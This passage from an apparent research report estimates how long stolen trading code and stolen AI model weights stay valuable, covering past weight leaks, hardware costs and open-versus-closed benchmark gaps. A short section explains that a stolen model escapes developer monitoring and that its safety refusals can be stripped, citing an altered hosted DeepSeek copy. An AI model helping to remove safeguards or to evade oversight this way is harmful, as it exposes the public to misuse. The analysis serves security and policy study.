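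Both percentages compare averages over long periods, so neither is a half-life. A predictor that lost its value within weeks of publication could give the same result as one that lost it slowly over ten years. The returns also exclude trading costs, which might use up much of the remaining 0.42%.

Julien Pénasse's *Understanding Alpha Decay* (2022) describes how a signal's decline can temporarily raise its measured returns. For example, if a group of shares worth $100 each trades at $80, a buyer earns a little extra each year. Once other investors learn of the bargain, they bid the price up to $100, and existing holders gain 25% at once. A researcher who includes that gain in the average will overstate what the signal normally earned. A thief could make the same mistake, because the signal's record may look best just as the opportunity closes.

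### How long a fund manager's purchases pay off

*Alpha Decay* (Di Mascio, Lines and Naik, 2014) studies the trades of professional fund managers, which are closer to private information than published predictors are. The data came from Inalytics, a monitoring firm that Di Mascio runs, and covered 692 share portfolios at 206 management companies between 2001 and 2013, with 1.15 million orders worth $1.8 trillion. For each purchase, the researchers measured how much the share later earned beyond what market movements and three well-known patterns in share prices would explain.

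The excess return averaged 0.37% in the first month after a purchase and shrank to about zero by the twelfth. It did not reverse afterwards, which suggests that the managers had found underpriced shares rather than pushed prices up temporarily. If the excess return had fallen in a straight line, someone who copied the purchases three and a half months late would have missed half the total gain. The decline seems to have been steeper at first, so the delay that would lose half the gain is probably a little shorter.

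Competition made a measurable difference only in the first three months. Di Mascio and colleagues used the number of stock analysts covering a company as a sign of how many investors were studying it. When coverage was one standard deviation higher, the excess return was about a quarter smaller in the first month and 0.058 percentage points a month smaller over the rest of the first quarter. The managers kept buying the same share in small amounts for about a year, which helped to hide what they knew and probably slowed the decline.

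These managers were slow investors, with a median holding period of a year and a half, and the study does not prove that their trading habits caused the pattern. Because it tracks individual purchases and not how managers chose them, the result is a fair guide to how long a stolen list of planned purchases would keep its value. A thief with the manager's method could use it to pick different shares the following month.

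All of these data are from 2013 or earlier. Trading firms now use AI to search prices and company news for patterns, which ought to shorten the life of any signal that several firms can find, though the size of the effect is a guess.

### Testimony about two-week algorithms

The best-known figures for how long high-frequency trading algorithms last are anecdotal. In WatersTechnology's *The Dying Lifecycle of an Algorithm* (2011), Simon Garland of the database company Kx Systems recalled a trader telling him that a typical algorithm now lasted about two weeks. The shortest lifespans had once been about seven weeks. Garland said the figure surprised him, and that firms could not send their best people on holiday because they needed a new algorithm every two weeks.

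This is one trader's remark, passed on by a supplier and now 15 years old, and it may refer to something other than prediction. The same article quotes Stephen Temes of Lincoln Capital, who complained that other firms' programs looked for his orders and traded against them. An algorithm whose orders other firms can recognize can quickly become useless even if its forecasts are still accurate, and its owner might only need to disguise the orders to make it useful again. The two-week figure is best treated as a lower limit for one fast and visible kind of trading.

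### One thief compared with the whole market

A journal article is available to every trading firm, whereas a stolen file usually reaches only one. The thief also wants to keep the rule from other firms, almost as much as the owner does. This suggests that McLean and Pontiff's 43% overstates the damage from a theft.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A thief gets settings that the owner has already tested, while readers of a journal have to turn an idea into a working system. Di Mascio and colleagues also review theoretical work on traders with private information. When two traders know exactly the same thing, each hurries to act first, and the price absorbs the information almost at once. When their information only overlaps, the shared part loses its value quickly, but each can exploit the rest slowly. An exact copy of the code gives a thief the same information as the owner,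 which is the case where these models predict the fastest loss of value. However, the owner may not know about the theft, in which case only the thief will hurry.

How fast a signal loses value also depends on how much money can be traded on it before its returns disappear. The academic predictors apply to thousands of shares, so many investors can use one before that happens. Some private strategies work in a single small market, where one large rival is enough to eliminate the returns.

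Jane Street's *Amended Complaint* (2024) describes a strategy that the New York trading firm started researching in 2018, with a team that grew from five people to about 25. The firm said it knew of no competitor using anything similar. Two traders who had worked on the strategy left for the hedge fund Millennium in February 2024. According to the complaint, Jane Street's profits from the strategy fell significantly within weeks, and a newcomer to the same market began placing orders that mirrored Jane Street's.

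Jane Street filed the amended complaint 81 days after the first trader's last day, so the alleged delay to first use was less than three months. Profits can fall for many reasons, and a firm that is suing has an incentive to blame the defendants. The accusation also concerned what the two traders knew and did not depend on a copied file. If the accusation is accurate, traders can take a strategy to a competitor from memory, and one competitor can reduce its profits more in weeks than publication does in years.

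### The case against Richard Ho

The largest claim about stolen trading code comes from Headlands. In January 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Richard Ho, a former trader at the firm, with stealing source code that had cost more than $1 billion to develop. That is about a hundred times the estimate for Goldman's system. Ho has pleaded not guilty.

According to prosecutors, as reported in Legal Newsline's *Trader charged with stealing trade secrets from former employer* (2025), Ho worked at Headlands from July 2019 to August 2021 and secretly started his own firm in spring 2021. Dolmetsch identifies the firm as One R Squared and reports that it began trading in Chinese markets in spring 2022, then moved on to the exchanges CME and ICE. The indictment, quoted in Investment Executive's *Quant trader accused of stealing code*, alleges that the theft let Ho "quickly launch" the firm.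 Its first trades came about eight months after he left Headlands. The delay since the alleged copying would have been longer, because he would have had to copy the code while he still worked there.

Headlands claims that Ho's trading later cost it tens of millions of dollars a month. If that is true, the code cannot have gone out of date very fast. After eight months, it would have kept almost none of its value with a half-life of two weeks, 16% with a half-life of three months, and 63% with a half-life of one year. Headlands also says that One R Squared was making the same trades from the same alphas, which means that Headlands must still have been using them.

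A profitable start after eight months could have other explanations. Ho had spent two years as a researcher at Headlands and recruited several of its employees, so his team could have replaced failing signals with new ones. Some of the value may also have been in the models rather than the individual signals. Headlands is also seeking damages, which gives it a reason to blame Ho for profits it might have lost anyway.

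His lawyer, David Meister, argued the opposite in a court filing, contrasting trading code with the secret recipe for Coca-Cola and writing that, "like an open can of Coke, it quickly goes stale". He offered no measurement, at least in the passage that Dolmetsch quotes, and a short shelf life would help his client by making the alleged secrets worth less. Tower Research Capital, a rival that Headlands accuses of working with Ho, told a judge that its own secrets would lose their value "almost instantly" if a competitor saw them. That claim also suited Tower's case, since it was resisting a subpoena at the time. Both claims could be right, because Meister was describing the effect of time and Tower the effect of exposure.

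On 1 June 2026 Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to dismiss the charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Quant Fails to Get $1 Billion Source-Code Theft Charge Tossed* (2026). Ho's lawyers had argued that the indictment was too vague about what he had allegedly stolen. They had some grounds for this, because prosecutors first listed 61 portions of code, then replaced the list three days later with 54 files, only some of which had been on the first list, according to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026). Vargas found the indictment adequate but ordered the government to specify the secrets.

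At a hearing in September, an FBI software expert compared code from the two firms. According to the courtroom notes in Lee (2026), in *Extra*, she likened the two sets of code to textbooks with the same chapters and sections, and concluded that One R Squared's code derived from Headlands'. Headlands had chosen the files for her, and she conceded that she had no education in financial trading. Ho says that he wrote his firm's code himself. Judge Vargas said the key question was whether the code was unique or whether about 20 other firms used it too. The answer also affects how long stolen code stays valuable, since code that 20 competitors already have gives a thief little advantage even on the first day.

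The judge postponed the trial from September to November so the two sides could argue over a defence witness, according to Law360's *Quantitative Trader's Trade Secret Trial Pushed To November*. Ho has since told the jury that he used no secret recipe at his new firm, Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial* reports. No outlet appears to have reported a verdict by early December 2026. A conviction would establish that Ho stole trade secrets, but the jury doesn't have to decide how long they stayed valuable.

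### What a thief needs besides the code

Ernest Chan, a veteran trader whom Dolmetsch interviewed, called well-built source code a "gold mine" for someone with the right infrastructure. A thief needs money to trade with, since even a very accurate signal earns little on a small account. Fast trading also requires computers close to the exchange, a direct connection to it, and permission to trade, either as a member or through a broker.

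Headlands alleges that Ho got most of this from Tower, where he worked from 2012 to 2015. It claims that Tower put $15 million into One R Squared and executed its trades on a platform fast enough to trade before Headlands. That sum would be less than the alleged losses for one month. Tower has described One R Squared as an outside service provider and said there is no evidence of Headlands code in its own systems. Prosecutors have not accused Tower of wrongdoing. If Headlands is right, a small firm with a stolen signal can beat the signal's owner by trading on another firm's faster platform, so the code may be worth more to the thief than to the firm that wrote it.

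Ho also had experience that would be useful to a new firm even without the stolen code. At Headlands he had helped expand trading in China and arranged connections with foreign exchanges and brokers. An outside hacker who took the same files would have to learn how to do this or hire someone who knew.

How long the thief can keep trading depends on data and skilled staff. The models need live prices to make predictions, and researchers need years of past prices to adjust the models. Replacing signals that have stopped working is expensive. Jane Street says it risked substantial capital on trades whose main purpose was to test its ideas about the market. The thief would have to do this kind of research to continue after the stolen signals stop working, and a firm able to do it might have found similar signals lawfully.

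### The best available figures

Trading code takes up little space. At 40 characters a line, the 500,000 lines that Sergey Aleynikov uploaded would come to about 20 megabytes, or roughly $500,000 of development cost per megabyte. According to Lee, prosecutors seized 15 terabytes from One R Squared's cloud storage, but the secrets on the prosecutors' second list were in 54 files.

| Quantity | Figure | Chief weakness |
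|---|---|---|
| Delay to first use | Under 3 months in Jane Street's case, about 8 months after Ho left Headlands | Both are allegations; Ho's delay excludes time before he left |
| Shelf life of a fund manager's purchase | Half the gain gone in about 3½ months, nearly all in 12 | Slow investors; assumes a steady decline |
| Shelf life of a published predictor | Loses about 43% of its remaining return after publication | An average over many years; publication differs from theft |
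| Shelf life of a high-frequency algorithm | 2 to 7 weeks | Second-hand remarks from 2011 |
| Shelf life of models and infrastructure | Probably years, with maintenance | No measurements |
| Size | About 20 megabytes for Goldman's system | Estimated from the number of lines |
| Cost of complementary assets | $15 million for One R Squared | Alleged; excludes the cost of building Tower's platform |

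## Leaks of AI model weights and what it takes to run them

Someone with stolen trading code still needs money to trade with and a fast connection to an exchange, while someone with stolen model weights seems to need only chips, which anyone can rent. Three leaks between 2022 and 2024 provide a rough test of this, because outsiders obtained the models without permission and wrote openly about what they did with them.

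### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI, an American company that sells AI writing and drawing tools, opened a service for anime-style images on 3 October 2022. It had built the service's model by further training Stable Diffusion, a free image model. Within a week, hackers had broken into the company's repositories, and its image models and source code were circulating on the message board 4chan. The model had about a billion weights, or roughly 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Strangers were using it within days, helped by a free program for running Stable Diffusion. The program's maintainer quickly added support for one of NovelAI's features.

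GitHub (2022) published a takedown notice from NovelAI on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the leak. By then hobbyists had blended the weights into their own models, and most of the anime models later built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew on the leak. Parts of the leaked weights probably stayed in use for a year or more, even among people who never had the original file.

Meta's LLaMA was a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta offered it to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and it leaked a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In a post reproduced in gHacks' *Brace for impact*, a user reported on 4 March, the day after the leak, that he had loaded the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end gaming card can provide. He doubted the model's first answer,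 which is unsurprising because Meta had trained LLaMA to continue text, not to follow instructions.

Programmers soon reduced the hardware requirements and taught LLaMA to follow instructions. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest version on a laptop by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This compression, called quantisation, cut the file from 14 gigabytes to about 4. On 13 March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions. They held back its weights while they talked to Meta, but within days others had repeated the training on a single gaming graphics card.

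Meta asked websites to remove the leaked files, and people promptly put up new copies. That June, US senator Josh Hawley complained to the company in *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) that such a model "will always be available to bad actors" once it is public. Meta had said it would not give up open research, Fortune reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, which was better and free for most commercial uses, so the leaked LLaMA was worth having for at most four and a half months.

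A model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and on 4chan in late January 2024. Within days, it matched or beat Mixtral, the best free model from the French company Mistral, in users' tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access leaked a quantised and watermarked copy. At 4 bits each, the model's 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on two gaming graphics cards.

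A quantised copy is awkward to train further, so outsiders converted Miqu back to a 16-bit format. Some then interleaved copies of its layers to make larger models, such as *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, which has 103 billion weights. Mensch did not ask for the leaked model's removal, and joked that the poster "might consider attribution". On 18 April, less than three months after the leak, Meta released Llama 3, which was better at most tasks. But Llama 3 could handle only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, compared with Miqu's 32,000, so people working with long documents had a reason to keep using Miqu until Llama 3.1 raised the limit in July.

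### Why these were easy cases

The leaks support the claim that a thief can run weights almost at once. Strangers got LLaMA running in a day and the other two models in a few days at most. But free software could already run all three. NovelAI's model was a variant of Stable Diffusion, Miqu shared the design of Llama 2, and Meta had published the code for running LLaMA. A closed model may have a design no outsider has seen, and a thief with only the weights would have to write software to match it. A skilled team might do that in a few weeks, but no leak has tested that estimate.

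The leaks also attracted thousands of volunteers who shared their improvements, whereas thieves who want to keep a model to themselves have only their own staff to work on it. The leaked models were also small, even compared with those anyone can now download.

### The search for a confirmed theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This finding presumably refers to leading closed models, since hackers took NovelAI's weights in 2022. The LLaMA and Miqu weights were apparently passed on by people with authorised access.

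The closest to a confirmed case since then is a breach at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms. In early October 2026, intruders used its internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. On 9 November Fireworks disclosed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The "secrets" were passwords and similar credentials. Fireworks has not said whether the incomplete models were partial files, which would not run, or copies that customers had saved partway through training, which would.

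The intruders may not have wanted the models. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) links the breach to "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack accounts with AI providers and resell access to the models, running up charges of as much as $100,000 a day. A hijacked account comes with chips, software and an up-to-date model, so while it lasts, it is better than a stolen file for a criminal who wants money quickly. In a second breach, on 24 October, intruders ran their own program on Fireworks' development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

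In another 2026 incident, a hacker took source code and customer data from the music generator Suno, according to the OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026). The same year, an intruder reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Neither account mentions stolen weights.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have confirmed the theft of a leading developer's finished model. It is fairly unlikely that anyone has stolen and published one, because people would have noticed, as they did with Miqu. A government that had stolen one for its own use would keep quiet, and the developer might not know. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence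 against theft by states.

### The size of a leading model

Closed developers do not publish the size of their models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released a model that is close to theirs in performance. Kimi K3 came out with downloadable weights on 27 July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's documentation, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as Miqu, at 4 bits each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the file size is

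2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The true figure is a little higher because Kimi K3's number format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight, or 1.49 terabytes. The published files come to about 1.54 terabytes, so some parts are probably stored in a more precise format. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 5.6 terabytes.

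Downloading 1.54 terabytes at 100 megabits per second takes about 34 hours, but copying the files to another drive takes under an hour. File size therefore does almost nothing to stop a model from spreading after the first transfer.

### Chips for one user and for a million

A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it to answer at a useful speed. NVIDIA's B300, a data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six would hold Kimi K3. Servers normally come with eight, which leaves about 760 gigabytes for the text of users' conversations. Kimi K3's documentation lists a Dell server with B300s as compatible. The weights alone would need 20 of the older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, or in practice three servers of eight.

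Prices vary with the contract and the date. As a working assumption, an eight-chip B300 server costs about $500,000 to buy, or $5 per chip per hour to rent. Running one copy of the model on a rented server then costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month, which would add up to the purchase price in 17 months. Renting makes more sense for a thief whose model will probably be out of date before then, unless the chips will be useful for something else afterwards.

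Memory is the main obstacle for anyone without such a server. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 subnetworks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion weights, about 4% of the total, are active at once, but the next token may need different experts, so the computer needs access to all of them. A home computer could keep the weights on a solid-state drive and fetch the active ones for each token, but it would have to read about 52 gigabytes each time, which takes more than seven seconds at 7 gigabytes a second. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take around two hours. Keeping the most frequently used parts in memory would help somewhat, but the computer would still be too slow for most purposes.

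Serving customers takes far more hardware. If a million people each generate 10,000 tokens a day, the service must produce 116,000 tokens a second on average, and perhaps twice that at busy times. If one server produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, meeting the busy-time demand takes 47 servers with 376 chips in total, which would cost about $23 million to buy. The actual speed could be several times higher or lower, depending on the length of the conversations and how well engineers tune the software. Even Moonshot struggled to keep up when demand for Kimi K3 surged within 48 hours, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

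The hypothetical thief in the earlier model paid $20 million for complementary assets. That is close to the price of buying the 376 chips needed to serve a million people, but renting those chips for four months would cost only about $5.5 million. Running just one copy of the model would cost much less.

### Dollars per gigabyte

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls weights the end product of a developer's entire investment. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If a closed model cost $300 million and its file were as large as Kimi K3's, its value density would be about $195,000 per gigabyte. For costs of $200 million to $900 million, the figure would range from $130,000 to $580,000.

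The central estimate of the weights' value is only $195 per megabyte, whereas the trading code that Sergey Aleynikov copied from Goldman Sachs had cost roughly $500,000 per megabyte to develop. The weights are worth stealing because their total value is about 30 times the cost of Goldman's system. The same model stored at 16 bits per weight would be worth only about a quarter as much per megabyte, although the thief would gain almost nothing from the extra bits.

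These figures are based on development costs, so they are most useful for comparing the cost of building a model with the cost of using one. A $500,000 server is less than 0.2% of $300 million, which supports the claim in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that stolen weights could in some cases give a thief full use of a model for a tiny fraction of its training cost.

The same comparison does not show that the thief gains years of progress, though *AI Security Priorities* warns that a rival who steals weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so many thieves could get a model nearly as good for free.

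### What the weights lack

Besides the weights, a company that sells access to a model has software that divides the work among chips, and tools that let the model search the web, edit files or run programs. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of one such tool, the programming assistant Claude Code, because of a packaging error. CPO Magazine puts the code at about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, which is about as many lines as Aleynikov copied.

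A thief who steals a model's weights also needs tools to use with them, but test results for Kimi K3 suggest that free or rival tools may work nearly as well as the developer's own. On DeepSWE, a test of programming ability, the model scored 67.5 with Kimi Code, the programming tool that Moonshot makes and recommends, and 67.3 with a much simpler free tool. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Kimi Code. Its score on a very hard general exam rose from 43.5 to 56.0 when it could use tools.

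Using a model well can also require instructions. Users of Kimi K3 have to send the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, because Moonshot trained it that way. Anyone can read this in the documentation. Someone with the stolen weights of a closed model might not know about such a requirement and could get poor answers for some time before finding out why.

The weights also come without the training data. Kimi K3's weights are public, but NVIDIA, which offers the model on its website, lists the size and collection methods of its training data as undisclosed. A thief also doesn't get the developer's later fixes and better versions, or the help available to paying customers, but can still train the model further for their own purposes, as LLaMA's users did.

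### What a thief can remove

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons. They also monitor how customers use the models and can close suspicious accounts. This monitoring runs on the developer's own systems, so it doesn't cover a stolen copy run elsewhere. The trained refusals remain in the copy until someone changes the weights.

Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove such safeguards from open-weight models much more easily than from closed ones. Removing them can have little effect on performance. In November 2026, an intruder replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model offered by the hosting company Prime Intellect, with an altered copy that refused almost nothing. The copy ran for 53 hours and scored the same as the original on two tests of ability, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek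 Model for 53 Hours*.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a precaution that is harder to undo, because the model never learns the material and removing refusals will not bring it back. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering was ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. Filtering may also deprive the model of some useful knowledge, and a thief who had the missing material could still train the model on it.

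### Costs for an individual, a firm and a state

The estimates below are for a model of Kimi K3's size that existing software can run. They use the same assumed prices. In this scenario, the state runs 10,000 copies at once, enough to give many officials or automated agents constant access.

| Quantity | Individual, one copy | Firm, a million customers | State, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to first use | 1–3 days | Weeks to months | Days for one copy, months or more for all |
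| Size of file | 1.54 terabytes | 1.54 terabytes | 1.54 terabytes |
| Chips | 8 | 376 | 80,000 |
| Purchase price | $500,000 | $23 million | $5 billion |
| Monthly rent | $29,000 | $1.4 million | $290 million |

The estimated delay for an individual is based on small models, and the delays for a firm and a state are guesses. The chip prices don't include staff costs, and the purchase prices also leave out electricity and buildings.

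An individual would struggle to find a use for stolen weights that justifies renting the hardware to run them. Chatting with the model isn't worth the rent, because a subscription to a better one costs at most a few dollars a day. Crime might justify the expense. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. But GLM 5.3 is free, so even a criminal has reason to steal a closed model's weights only if that model is considerably better.

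A firm can afford the chips but has more to lose. If it sells access to the stolen model, any customer could be the developer checking for a watermark or for answers that resemble its own model's. Using the model only inside the company is safer but leaves fewer ways to earn back the cost. Many firms would do better to run Kimi K3 lawfully. The chip-rental company Hyperstack already publishes an overview of Kimi K3 for potential customers.

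A state can ignore lawsuits and may already own the chips. If it only wants to study the stolen model for weaknesses or give a small team access, one server is enough and it could start within days. Large-scale use is harder for a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips, as China has found under US export controls. Such a country would have to take chips away from other work to run thousands of copies.

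## Benchmark measurements of how soon AI models are overtaken

Stolen weights give an advantage in capability only until an equally good model is free to download, so how long that advantage lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Researchers measure that gap with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as programming problems, that they give to every model and score the same way.

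In one recent case, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). By that measure, someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of every free model for 64 days. Getting it to run in two weeks would have used up more than a fifth of that time. A company that took three months to build a service around it would have launched with a model no better than one its competitors could download.

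### How researchers measure the gap

Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, he measures the lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open weights became public. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

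The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it averaged how long open-weight models had taken to reach each level of the index since January 2023. For its May 2026 estimate, it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the latest date when the best closed model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark data many times and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials.

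The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps without help. Epoch AI built a separate cybersecurity index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses this index to assess GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

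| Source and date | Ability | Gap | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | The best since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | The best from January to May 2026 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 |
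| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's rule is lenient toward open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the rule could treat the two models as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the average gap rose from four months to six.

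Developers can also prepare their models for benchmarks whose questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks in mid-2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Preparation probably explains much of the difference, but hosting may explain some of it. Testers with private questions often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies so that the developer doesn't see the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

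The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 48 days later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on a selection of programming, research and office tasks. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3 scored lower than Fable 5, and the first open-weight model to pass it may have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Depending on the test, Fable 5 could therefore have been overtaken in seven weeks or nearly five months. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it.

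A model can be only slightly behind on average but far behind in the ability a thief wants. In July 2026 the US and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's index, but it was no substitute for a stolen closed model for someone who wanted exploits.

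The range in AISI's estimate comes from a similar difference. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on the short tasks, but only one almost seven months older on the simulated networks. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and judged it significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The two assessments are compatible because capability can jump sharply within a few months. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in April 2026, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

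All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open-weight models, but a thief wants to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. The figures include a lead that hasn't ended only for the time it has lasted so far, or leave it out. If Fable 5.2, the leader on 3 December, were to stay ahead for a year, none of the estimates above would yet show it.

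### Is the gap closing?

Under the October 2025 method, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model a few months later. But Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Ergo 175 days.

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras. In their tests, open-weight models caught up with each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the era before. In the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which the same tests had rated above Opus 4.5. By that comparison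 the time fell by less than a third, and three eras are also too few to establish a rule.

The gap AISI measured in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but the gap on private benchmarks has grown since DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier put the general gap at 4–8 months, using outside data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a longer range of 6–18 months and describes it as stable, but this is an analyst's overall judgement.

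In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made a bolder prediction, using a chart of the closing gap to choose an exact day. Raschka's measurement of 93 days happens to have the same date.

The gap also depends on whether companies keep publishing their best weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a time because of the cybersecurity risk, and Meta and Alibaba have both wavered between open and closed releases. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed developers could also pull ahead by continually training their models on user feedback. Stolen weights would then stay ahead of the free models for longer but fall behind the developer's own model faster, because the thief would get none of the later feedback.

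### New versions and falling prices

A closed model usually loses its place as the best on sale before a free model matches it. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a leading model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the previous era and every 213 in the one before. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 within another 71. On 23 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Fable 5.2 had set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

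A thief who sells access to an older model has to compete on price, and prices for a given ability fall quickly. AISI compared what pairs of models cost to run on cybersecurity tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, which is four months newer and about as capable on short tasks, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is five months newer, cost $0.28. These are list prices, and an open-weight developer may charge little to win customers, but the thief would still have to match those prices.

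The newest models follow the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 and two above Fable 5.1. It costs half as much as Opus 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). People with modest needs soon don't even have to rent a server. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

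The original developer can still earn a lot from a model that leads for only two or three months. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's added annual revenue since May 2025 at more than $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. At that rate, two days of sales would exceed the $300 million assumed earlier for developing a model. But much of the money goes on chips to serve customers and on research for the next model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) names research as the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. A successful model probably earns back its own training cost before it is replaced, but companies seldom publish revenue by model, so outsiders cannot check. A thief avoids the cost of research but has to find customers in the same few months.

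### An outdated model can still do harm

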